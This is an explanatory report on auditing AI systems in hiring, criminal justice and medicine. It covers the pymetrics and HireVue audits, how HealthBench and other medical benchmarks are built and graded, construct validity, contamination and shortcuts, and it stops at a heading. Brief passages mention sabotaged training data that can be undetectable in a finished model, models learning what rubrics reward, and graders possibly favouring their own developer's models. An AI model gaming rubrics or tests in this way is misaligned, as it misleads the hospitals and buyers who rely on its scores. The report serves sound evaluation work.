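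But the levels centre on the developer. An auditor could spend years inside the company and reach level 3 without learning whether patients at a particular hospital follow the chatbot's advice, so the hospital would have to add its own outcome data. Cost is another obstacle, but customers can share some of it. If 100 hospitals split a $300,000 audit of the same chatbot, each would pay $3,000 and could then pay for a smaller test on its own patients. In criminal justice, a confidential report may satisfy the county that bought a risk score, but a defendant cannot challenge evidence that only the auditor has seen.

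### Two audits that hiring vendors commissioned

The 2020 audit of pymetrics produced fairly strong evidence for a narrow claim. The company asks job applicants to play twelve short games and compares their play with that of the employer's best staff. It claimed that every model it released had passed the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which the lowest group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The auditors read the company's code, which included records from seven completed client projects. They confirmed that the code applied the rule correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. They also could not get a biased model past the company's checks by supplying distorted data about an employer's staff.

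The auditors did find one weak point, which was that the software did not stop employees from releasing a model without testing it for bias. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors judged reasonable. They also found that some groups had more missing data than others, but filling the gaps by different methods did not substantially change the results.

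The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They did not evaluate how well the models predict job performance. They also assumed the company had given them genuine code and data, although they watched an employee build and release a model as a check. An employer could therefore use the audit as evidence that the standard product screened for group differences in summer 2020, but not that it picked good workers.

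The terms of the pymetrics audit were unusually open. Wilson published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report, which the auditors had written alone, in *Algorithm Audits*. The company paid the auditors' university before receiving the findings and did not know which tests the auditors planned. It had 30 days to fix any fault before the auditors could discuss it publicly, but it could not stop them from publishing.

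Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, acknowledge this openness but do not think it makes the work independent. They point out that pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, co-wrote the conference paper, and doubt that it would have appeared if the results had been bad. They cite reviews of medical research in which company-funded trials tended to favour the sponsor, even though such trials can be rigorous. The published contract partly addresses this concern, because it protected the auditors' right to report bad results. Their objection to the scope is harder to answer, because pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited", and employers who read that might not realise how much the auditors had left out.

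ORCAA's audit of HireVue reached a broader conclusion from weaker evidence. It covered one use of the company's ready-made assessments, in which software scored recorded interviews and games. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. According to Brookings, ORCAA did not analyse the company's data independently or test its models directly. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". On accuracy, the audit considered whether the scores matched those from trained human reviewers or psychometric tests, so it too did not establish whether high scorers did well in the job.

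The audit still found that HireVue's software referred videos to human scorers at different rates for different ethnic groups. The software referred about 5% of videos because they contained too little content. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue started scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referral rates but does not prove that the new scores were equally accurate for each group. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's assurances about which fixes it had made.

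Some of the sharpest criticism concerned how HireVue presented the audit. ORCAA had warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business, but HireVue's press release called it "a representative use case". Brookings accuses the company of misrepresenting the audit and criticises it for putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) raised the possibility that HireVue was partly trying to limit bad publicity. ORCAA's report shows that HireVue had begun to phase out facial analysis before the audit, so the audit deserves less credit for that change than Fortune's headline might suggest. HireVue says in its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) that it routinely commissions third-party audits.

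### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for weak audits that make a system look better than it is. Some commenters to NTIA warned of this, and of audits that turn into box-ticking. Even a careful auditor can make a bad system look respectable by answering the wrong question. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* argues that an auditor who starts after an institution has chosen its system's objective may end up certifying an unequal policy.

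Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to AI auditing can be harmful. In their view, internal audits easily become a way for companies to look safe, and standards the industry writes for itself lack credibility. Fixed standards also go out of date. ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained image handling in less than a year, so a standard written for the original product would soon have been inadequate.

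Under one proposal, a permanent board would keep revising the rules for how auditors work. No such board has a record in AI, so the proposal relies on comparisons with similar bodies in accounting, aviation and nuclear power. Auditors would examine how a company develops its systems as well as the finished product, because some faults, such as sabotaged training data, can be undetectable in the finished model.

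The main reply is that imperfect audits still reveal faults. Farley and Lansang say that independent auditors have already exposed real harms. Brookings, despite its criticism, thinks the HireVue audit gave the public slightly more information than a private review would have. Amazon reviewed its biased hiring tool privately, and the public learned of it only years later, from a reporter. NTIA's commenters disagreed about whether independent audits are possible before there are agreed criteria, but the agency still recommended requiring such audits for high-risk systems where regulators have the authority.

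Both sides can be right, because an audit produces a list of faults and a verdict. The developer's engineers can use the list even if the auditor missed other problems, but the verdict is more likely to mislead, since a buyer who sees a pass may stop asking questions. An auditor with limited access can reduce that risk by publishing the faults it found and what it didn't test, without declaring a pass.

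A standards board could also prevent some misleading claims. Brookings suggests that under clear standards, the HireVue exercise might count only as a case study or review. But a board would need legal powers to make an unwilling vendor open its records, and would have to use them. Brookings notes that the PCAOB has made little use of its oversight powers and that its effect on the market is uncertain.

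## Building a benchmark from professional work

An auditor with access to a system still needs cases to test it on and a way to score its answers. Many auditors and buyers take both from a public benchmark. They can interpret a system's score only if they know how the benchmark's makers chose the cases and defined a good answer.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a useful example because the company published so much of it. It contains 5,000 simulated conversations about health, each ending with a message for the chatbot to answer. TechRound reports that OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, whose checklists contain 48,562 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades each answer against these criteria. In April 2026 the company added HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases for systems that assist clinicians.

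### Choosing the tasks and cases

Benchmark developers first decide which work to cover. HealthBench, for example, includes conversations about emergencies and others in which the chatbot should ask for missing information. HealthBench Professional covers consultations, documentation and medical research.

A benchmark score doesn't measure work that the benchmark's makers left out. *InclusionMed* (2026) examined 388 medical benchmarks and found that 88% included English, while only 79 involved more than one round of conversation. The research team then chose five, including one of its own, for a combined ranking of 22 models. None of the five mainly tests advice to patients, so a hospital choosing a triage chatbot would learn little from the ranking.

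The next decision is how to sample the cases. A random sample of ordinary work shows how often a system fails in normal use, but it may contain few serious cases. OpenAI deliberately made HealthBench Professional harder than ordinary work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples came from doctors looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

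Suppose 10% of a clinic's cases are hard, and a model scores 30 on those and 80 on the rest. Its average at the clinic is 75. On a benchmark where 35% of cases are hard, the same model averages 62.5. The benchmark may be better at revealing the model's faults, but the clinic shouldn't expect the same average.

Somebody then has to write or collect the cases. Doctors who write cases can include every detail an expert needs to judge the answer, without risking anyone's privacy. Cases from real patients and medical notes are messier, so they are more realistic but harder to score. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well chatbots judge urgency, combines both kinds. Its cases come from five public datasets, including HealthBench and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.

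For cases with one clear answer, the 12 models tested averaged 79% on the HealthBench conversations and 61% on the Reddit posts. Part of the gap arose because three-quarters of the HealthBench conversations were emergencies, which the models classified most accurately. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the models had trouble with the way Reddit users write.

### Reference answers when experts disagree

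For some tasks, later events provide the reference answer. For example, a biopsy can show whether a tumour was malignant. Most advice has no such check, so the benchmark's makers have to ask experts, who often disagree.

Linzmayer and colleagues recruited 20 emergency physicians and had five of them rate each case separately. The physicians chose among four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately, or marked a case as falling between two neighbouring levels. Of the 667 cases they rated, they agreed enough on 450 to provide a reference answer. On the other 217, they agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

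A benchmark's makers could settle such cases by majority vote, but a system that agreed with two of the five physicians would then be marked wrong. They could also drop the cases, but that would leave out some of the decisions on which patients most need good advice. Linzmayer and colleagues kept the 217 cases as a separate set and compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of the physicians' ratings. No model's spread closely matched the physicians'. Another expert reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the panel's middle answer in only six, so more review would not necessarily have produced a better reference answer.

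HealthBench's doctors also disagreed with each other. OpenAI had two to five of them judge whether a given answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 29,511 of these cases and found that the doctors split on 22.5%. Removing the votes of the seven most strict or lenient doctors lowered that rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few outliers did not cause the disagreement.

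Missing context and ambiguous wording mattered more. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation had either problem, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A benchmark's makers can reduce disagreement by adding details to their cases, although Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation. Adding details also makes the cases less realistic, because real patients leave things out and a chatbot has to cope with that.

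### Choosing a format and writing a rubric

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score and leave little room for dispute about the correct answer. But patients don't give a chatbot answers to choose from, so a benchmark for advice usually needs free-text answers. A benchmark can also have the system carry out professional tasks. In PhysicianBench, one of the five benchmarks in the *InclusionMed* ranking, the system receives a clinician's instructions, looks up information in a simulated patient record, takes actions such as placing orders, and documents them.

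The scoring rule can matter as much as the format. PhysicianBench has 100 cases with 670 checkpoints in total, and a system passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the checkpoints but only 62% of the cases. The case pass rate is more useful to a hospital that wants to use the system unsupervised, while the checkpoint pass rate may matter more to a hospital whose staff will check each step.

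Free-text answers usually need a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In HealthBench, each criterion is worth from −10 to 10 points, with negative points for criteria that describe mistakes. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most it could have earned.

Suppose a user writes that her father, who is 68, could not lift his left arm for ten minutes this morning but now seems fine, and asks whether to book a doctor's appointment for next week. He may have had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. An invented rubric might look like this:

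| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises emergency care today | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Explains that it may have been a brief stroke-like attack | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Lists the signs that mean calling an ambulance | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Asks which medicines he takes | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Advises that an appointment next week is soon enough | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Recommends a new drug without checking his other medicines | −4 | −4 | 0 |
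| Total | 20 available | 11 | 2 |
| Score | | 55% | 10% |

Answer B meets more of the positive criteria than answer A but scores far lower, because the weights reflect how much each point matters to the patient. Choosing those weights is a medical and moral judgement. If the penalty for recommending a delay were two points instead of eight, answer B would score 40%.

An answer that said only that next week is soon enough would score −40%. HealthBench Professional lets individual answers score below zero and applies a floor of zero only to the final average. The average can still hide a dangerous failure. If a chatbot scores 60% on 99 conversations and −40% on the hundredth, its average is 59%. A hospital that has set a limit on under-triage needs to count the answers that recommended a dangerous delay, because it can't get that number from the average.

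### Checking the grader

Doctors cannot realistically grade every answer from every new model, so most rubric-based benchmarks use a language model as the grader. The makers then have to check the grader's scores against scores given by people.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's judgements with those of HealthBench's doctors and reported a macro F1 of 0.709. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "criterion met" and the F1 for "criterion not met". It is more informative than accuracy here because the doctors judged 77% of criteria to be met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

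As a grader, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with one another, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. The grader could therefore stand in for one more doctor, but we can't conclude from this that either is reliably right. Linzmayer and colleagues found something similar when they checked their own grader on 132 responses. It matched their two human raters 75% to 84% of the time, and the raters matched each other 73% of the time.

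A grader can agree well with doctors and still give scores that are too high or too low. If it makes 20 mistakes in 100 judgements, they roughly cancel out when half are too generous and half too harsh, but inflate the score when all are too generous. *MeditronFO* (2026) gives an example with Google's Gemma-4-31B as the grader. Gemma's macro F1 was 0.698 on the doctors' judgements, slightly better than the 0.672 that doctors achieved against each other. Yet it scored one of OpenAI's models 6.9 points higher on HealthBench than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader, and 6.4 points lower on a subset restricted to criteria that several doctors had validated. A more lenient grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave a score 16.3 points above OpenAI's figure on the full benchmark.

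Two HealthBench scores are comparable only if the same grader produced them with the same settings. Buyers should check a vendor's documentation for which grader and settings it used, because changing the grader can change a score by more than a new model does.

Graders might also favour models from their own developer. In the *InclusionMed* ranking, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came first and second in reasoning. That category consists of two benchmarks. OpenAI models graded both, and GPT-6.1 Sol itself graded one. The two models may well deserve their places, but a second set of grades from another company's model, or from doctors, would have made the result more convincing.

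### Comparing the system with people

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent professional would get. OpenAI therefore had physicians answer the HealthBench Professional cases, with unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder reports these results from the launch:

| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
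| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians' score of 43.7 is their average share of the available rubric points on a set of unusually hard cases, so it does not mean that they got most of the cases wrong. A doctor who answers a colleague correctly in two sentences gets no credit for the other things the rubric lists. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT for Clinicians also show that a rubric score differs from an error rate. The product scored 59.0, but when doctors tried it before launch in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate.

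Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric, which could put brief human answers at a disadvantage. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts each grade for the length of the answer before averaging, which should make the comparison fairer. But adjusted and unadjusted scores can't be compared directly. In its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean internet company NAVER reports an unadjusted score of 59.18 for its medical model, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. ChatGPT for Clinicians has a similar score, but with the length adjustment.

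OpenAI's choice of cases probably helped the physicians, because doctors had looked for conversations that models handled badly and nobody had looked for ones that physicians handle badly. The physicians could also take as long as they liked, which they can't do on a busy ward. The result is fairly good evidence that the product writes fuller answers to difficult written questions than physicians do, but not that patients do better when their doctors use it.

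Newer models score higher still. *InclusionMed* reran HealthBench Professional on models from late 2026, with the length adjustment, and divided the cases into five kinds of work. Without the tools of a special clinical product, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61 on each kind, and therefore at least 61 overall. Claude Opus 5.5 scored at least 58 on each.

Some of the smaller breakdowns are less reliable. For example, the ten top-ranked models scored from 29 to 85 on follow-up and monitoring, but HealthBench Professional contains at most six such cases.

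### Keeping some cases private

Anyone can check a public benchmark for mistakes and rerun it on a new model. But its questions and answers can end up in later models' training data and inflate their scores. Its makers can guard against this by keeping some cases private. If a model does much better on the public cases than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably learned from the public ones.

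The private benchmark in the *InclusionMed* ranking has 312 diagnostic puzzles. The team adapted them from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and removed the diagnoses. Keeping the puzzles private protects them less than it appears to, because a model may have learned from the published reports, which include the diagnoses. A hospital can do better with cases from its own recent records, which no model has seen. It should still make sure that the developer is not allowed to keep the questions, since running the test on the developer's servers reveals them. Outsiders cannot check private cases for mistakes, so a second group of experts should do so before anyone relies on the results.

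Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench scores ranging from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 59.8 for o3. By late 2026, eight models scored so similarly on HealthBench that *InclusionMed* left the benchmark out of its ranking. It also dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the best models scored too close to full marks. Such benchmarks are of little help in choosing between leading models, but a hospital could still use them to reject a model that falls below a minimum standard.

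### When the developer builds the test

OpenAI wrote HealthBench Professional, supplied the grader and announced that its own product had come first. A company tends to test for the qualities it values, and it trains its models to have them. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and their feedback becomes rubrics that researchers use to measure new versions. HealthBench Professional comes from the same company and its rubrics also come from physicians' judgements, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than a competitor's, even without any cheating.

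NAVER's results show how much a model's score can depend on practice with rubrics. The company trained its model partly on simulated consultations. Another AI model wrote rubrics, and the training rewarded answers that satisfied them. The model's unadjusted score on HealthBench Professional rose from 42 to 59, while its scores on four multiple-choice medical tests stayed the same or rose slightly. The model may have become better at consultations, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. It may also have learned what rubrics tend to reward. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites another project in which training on rubrics raised a model's score on the hardest HealthBench conversations from 9 to 33 but lowered its score on a test of medical knowledge from 22 to 18.

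The headline comparison also favored OpenAI because it matched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product with its own search tools, against competitors' models. GPT-5.4 alone led Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance with 525 cases. Most of the product's lead came from what OpenAI had built around the model, and the chart included no other company's clinical product.

In OpenAI's defence, it released the cases and the scoring method so that others can repeat the test, and it has pointed to outside benchmarks on which its models also rank at the top. If doctors were looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, the test may also be harder for those models. *InclusionMed* confirmed that OpenAI's newer models do well on HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the ten leading models in all six medical specialties that the paper named.

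But on PhysicianBench, the same model came seventh of the ten, passing 46% of cases against 62% for Claude Fable 5.1. The two benchmarks measure different skills, so this doesn't prove that HealthBench Professional favours OpenAI. But a hospital that looked only at OpenAI's benchmark would choose a different model than if it looked only at PhysicianBench. A buyer can reasonably use a developer's own benchmark to find weaknesses in that developer's models, but needs at least one test that none of the developers wrote to choose between them.

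### Building a test from clinical records

Wu, Gu and colleagues at Mass General Brigham assembled the benchmark *BRIDGE* (2025) from existing clinical text. It has 87 tasks in nine languages. Of these tasks, 68 use medical records or case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. A model might have to assign a billing code or extract a diagnosis from a hurried note full of abbreviations.

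Wu and colleagues used the reference answers that came with the original datasets instead of writing new ones. Some of these answers came from people who had reviewed the text, and others from structured data in the patient's record. This let them build a test set of more than 138,000 items, far more than a panel of doctors could write. But any mistakes in the records carry over to the benchmark, so a model that chooses the right billing code loses the point if the hospital entered the wrong one.

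The best of 95 models scored 44.8, an average over 87 tasks, each with its own metric. If a model classifies 70% of messages correctly in one task and gets 20 out of 100 for matching the wording of a reference summary in another, its average is 45, but that is not the percentage of tasks it handled. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in June 2026, and Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) misread the score when it reported that even the strongest model "handled fewer than half" of the tasks.

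For the same reason, the article's contrast between 44.8 on BRIDGE and 92 on medical exams does not measure how much worse models perform outside exams. The two scores use different scales, and the meaning of 44.8 depends on what doctors would score on the same tasks.

The models also scored much higher when given five worked examples of a task. Of the 95 models, 91 improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. Five randomly chosen examples can't teach much medicine, so part of the original shortfall was probably due to unfamiliarity with each dataset's labels and answer formats. A hospital could supply such examples itself. The leading models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

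BRIDGE is still closer to much of a hospital's daily work than HealthBench, which contains no clinical records. A hospital should give more weight to BRIDGE if it wants software to read its notes, and to HealthBench if it wants a chatbot to answer patients.

### Why hiring and criminal justice have fewer benchmarks

Public benchmarks of this size are scarce in hiring and criminal justice, partly because the data are private. Job applications contain names, work histories and sometimes details of health or family. An employer that published them with its decisions would risk violating applicants' privacy and perhaps being sued for discrimination. Some court records are public, but others are sealed, and a vendor may treat the inputs to its risk score as a trade secret.

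Choosing the reference answers is harder. A panel of recruiters could rate CVs as doctors rate medical advice, but one employer's ideal applicant may not suit another. The benchmark's makers could use past hiring decisions instead, but then a tool that had learned to copy recruiters' prejudices would score highly. Later job performance would be a better standard, but it is unknown for rejected applicants, just as it is unknown how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

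For released defendants, researchers still have to rely on arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. The best-known public data, which ProPublica gathered to study Northpointe's COMPAS score, come from one Florida county.

A benchmark is possible when these obstacles are absent, as with facial recognition, which police forces use to identify suspects. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, and the government already holds millions of pictures with names attached. For years, developers have submitted their software to NIST, which tests it on photographs the developers never see, including police mugshots.

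Researchers can avoid part of the problem in hiring by testing a tool on matched pairs of invented CVs, since both versions should get the same score however good the applicant is. But a tool that scores everyone at random would also pass on average, so this test cannot show whether a tool picks good workers. To find that out, several employers could interview randomly chosen applicants, like the retailer in the earlier example, and give the results to an independent body that keeps them private and runs the tests. Each employer would have to spend time interviewing people its software had ranked near the bottom.

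## Checking that a benchmark measures what it claims to

A benchmark can have realistic cases, agreed answers and a reliable grader and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a model that has memorised a medical exam can score as well as one that could treat the patients the exam describes. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, because nobody can observe intelligence or depression directly, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

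### Three kinds of validity

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 patient cases and says that a chatbot's score on them measures its skill at triage. A hospital could check that claim in three ways.

| Validity | Question | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the cases cover the work? | Sort the 1,000 cases and a random sample of the hospital's own patients by age, complaint and urgency, and compare the shares |
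| Criterion | Does the score predict results outside the test? | Run several chatbots on real patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, and see whether the higher scorers make fewer mistakes |
| Construct | Does the score reflect triage skill or something else? | See whether scores agree more closely with other triage tests than with tests of unrelated skills, and whether they collapse once the hospital deletes the symptoms |

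A benchmark can pass one check and fail another. The cases might match the hospital's patients in age and complaint, but if the writers gave every emergency a longer description, a chatbot could use length to spot the emergencies. It would do much worse on real patients than on the benchmark. Psychologists now tend to treat all three checks as evidence about construct validity, so the term often covers them all.

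The same questions apply to hiring tools, such as whether the pymetrics games measure abilities that matter in a job.

### Comparing exam questions with patient records

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Beck Depression Inventory, a depression questionnaire, as a model for checking what a benchmark measures. One study found that the questionnaire covered six of the nine official criteria for depression at the time, partly covered two others, and left out agitation. Another study tested whether answers to its question about suicide predicted later attempts.

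Researchers rarely check whether medical benchmarks measure what they claim to. Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% of the studies used public benchmarks built from medical exams. Examiners designed those exams for people, and there is no strong reason to assume that a pass means the same for a language model.

To show that a hospital could test this, they took MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. They matched each question to ten notes from a large academic medical centre in which a doctor had chosen the same diagnosis or drug as the correct exam answer. They then compared how models did on the questions and on the matching patients.

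| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on patients | Accuracy on patients when it got the matching question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

The last column tests criterion validity most directly. For GPT-4, a correct exam answer barely predicted that it would get a similar patient right, since its accuracy rose only from 28% to 29%. For Orpomed and Biomerge the rise was 13 or 14 points, so their exam answers had some predictive value.

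The order of the models changed too. Llama 3 came second to last on MedQA and first on the patient cases. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between overall accuracy on the two is about zero, and only about 0.1 without GPT-4.

GPT-4 often gave no answer when shown the real notes, which lowered its accuracy for reasons that may have little to do with medical knowledge. The notes also came without answer options, which makes any question harder. Two patients with the same diagnosis can be very different, so some matches were probably poor. The experiment covered only seven older models and one hospital, so it is better evidence that hospitals can run such checks than of how badly MedQA predicts performance on real notes.

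Alaa and colleagues also found that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, compared with the hospital's notes. Its cases mention far fewer medical concepts than a real note, because the exam's writers leave out details that the question doesn't need. A doctor reading a patient's record, however, has to work out which details matter.

### What a correlation of 0.59 permits

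*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) studied criterion validity on a larger scale, comparing the benchmark scores of 85 models with 702 clinical evaluations of those models gathered from 168 studies. It used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Of the 15 benchmarks, MedQA correlated most strongly with the clinical evaluations, at 0.59. Medical benchmarks correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.79 on average.

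A buyer can use a correlation of 0.59 to draw up a shortlist. Kim and Yoon also report a Kendall's tau of 0.52 for MedQA. Tau is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the model with the higher MedQA score did better clinically in about 76% of pairs, so a buyer who always chose the higher scorer would pick the worse model about one time in four. The choice is likely to be harder among leading models, whose scores are close together.

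The correlation between benchmark scores and error rates can't justify approving a model, because it reflects how models rank, not how often they make errors. If three chatbots score 70, 80 and 90 on a benchmark and miss 30%, 20% and 10% of emergencies, the correlation is perfect, but all three exceed a hospital's limit of 5% missed emergencies.

MedQA's correlation also depends heavily on the task. It was 0.80 for recommending treatment, although that figure is based on only five tasks, and 0.52 for answering patients. For extracting information from clinical text it was 0.28, so a hospital that wants software to read its notes would learn little from a MedQA score.

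Even the correlation of 0.59 may overstate how well the benchmark tracks clinical performance. Kim and Yoon call their comparison data real-world clinical performance, but 39% of the evaluations used written patient cases, 23% used quizzes and 16% used questions from specialist exams. Two-thirds were multiple-choice. Much of the correlation is therefore between benchmark scores and scores on other tests. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were also missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them statistically from the rest.

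GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, correlated with clinical performance at 0.54, and a programming test at 0.52. A good test of medical knowledge should predict clinical performance much better than a mathematics test does. MedQA predicted it only slightly better, which suggests that its scores mostly reflect a model's general capability.

### Which patients and data are scarce

Benchmark makers seldom report what kinds of question their tests contain. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) sorted 18,707 questions from six public benchmarks for consumer health chatbots, after removing those that seemed to come from health professionals. The questions came from web searches, a medical forum, HealthBench's simulated conversations and fitness-tracker data.

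GPT-5.2 labelled each question in 16 fields, such as the patient's age group, the purpose of the question and whether it included test results. A simpler program labelled the fitness-tracker questions by fixed rules. As a check, Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 4,967 of the HealthBench questions again, and the two models agreed on 90% of the labels. Two doctors reviewed 80 questions and judged 97% of the labels reasonable, which is an easier standard to meet than choosing the same label independently.

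| What the question included or concerned | Share of the 18,707 |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 5.2% |
| Imaging reports | 3.8% |
| Text copied from medical records | 0.6% |
| Children | 6.4% |
| People over 65 | 4.6% |
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 0.6% at most |

Only 39 questions concerned malaria and 25 tuberculosis. By contrast, 24% were about acute symptoms, which matches the share of visits to American doctors' offices that are for new problems. Chronic disease is the main reason for 39% of office visits and prevention for 23%, so both look very scarce in the benchmarks. But people may ask a chatbot about different things than they see a doctor for, so visits are only a rough standard. The age figures are uncertain too, because the labels relied on clues in the question, and many older people don't mention their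 age.

A small share matters less if the number of questions is large. The benchmarks contain 981 questions with laboratory results, which would be enough to estimate an error rate if anyone reported scores on them separately. The 110 questions with text from medical records would give a much rougher estimate. Of the 73 questions about suicidal thoughts, 62 came from the forum and only nine from HealthBench or the fitness-tracker sets, so the benchmarks contain almost no evidence of how a chatbot handles such a crisis over several messages.

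Rajkomar and colleagues, who all work for Apple, argue that nobody can tell from these benchmarks whether models do worse on the scarce questions, and they did not test this themselves. They want benchmark makers to publish a profile of each benchmark's questions, much as medical journals expect trial reports to describe the patients, and have released software for producing one. A hospital could run the same software on a sample of its own patients' questions and compare the two profiles.

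### Contamination, saturation and shortcuts

Even a benchmark with the right mix of cases stops measuring skill if models can find the answers some other way. One such way is contamination, in which test questions leak into training data. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a 2026 review of 56 medical benchmarks, found widespread contamination risks that the benchmarks' makers had done nothing to reduce.

Besides keeping questions private, a benchmark's makers can check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on cases from before and after its training data ended. The model can't have trained on cases that first appeared after that date. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online communities where verified doctors answer questions. It tested 38 models on 2,756 cases, and 84% did worse on cases from after their training data ended.

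Contamination could explain this, but so could outdated medical knowledge. Yan and colleagues found that models recovered much of the loss when they could look up medical information, which suggests that outdated knowledge caused at least part of it. A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing only old and new cases for which the medical advice has not changed.

New cases also go stale, so the benchmark *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces its material twice a year with recent case reports.

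A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score close to full marks. OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 96% on MedQA by 2024. To detect saturation, a tester can compare the gap between the top models with the margin of error. On 1,000 questions, scores of 96% and 97% each have a margin of about one percentage point from chance alone, so the gap is weak evidence that one model is better. Mistakes in the reference answers make the comparison even less reliable. If 3% of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and one that scores higher has given some of the same wrong answers.

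A shortcut is a pattern that leads to the correct answer without the skill the test is supposed to measure. Testers usually look for shortcuts with a perturbation test, in which they change part of a question and check whether the answers change as they should. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks that test whether models can interpret pictures and video, three of them medical. Four leading models from 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy is luck, since random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Even so, the models owed more of their scores to the text than to the images.

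Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the public practice questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions that were not in its training data, it beat every leading model they tried and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on ReXVQA therefore does not prove that a model can read an X-ray. Better models will not change this, because the fault is in the benchmark's questions.

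GPT-5.1 did markedly worse on such a test when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. A tester who relied on that wording would underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

Removing images shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model relies on it when the image is there. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by replacing the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, though the new images may have been harder to interpret, which could explain some of the fall. On 175 other questions that doctors had judged impossible to answer without the image, GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was evidently using both the images and the shortcuts.

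### Whether a good score can justify deployment

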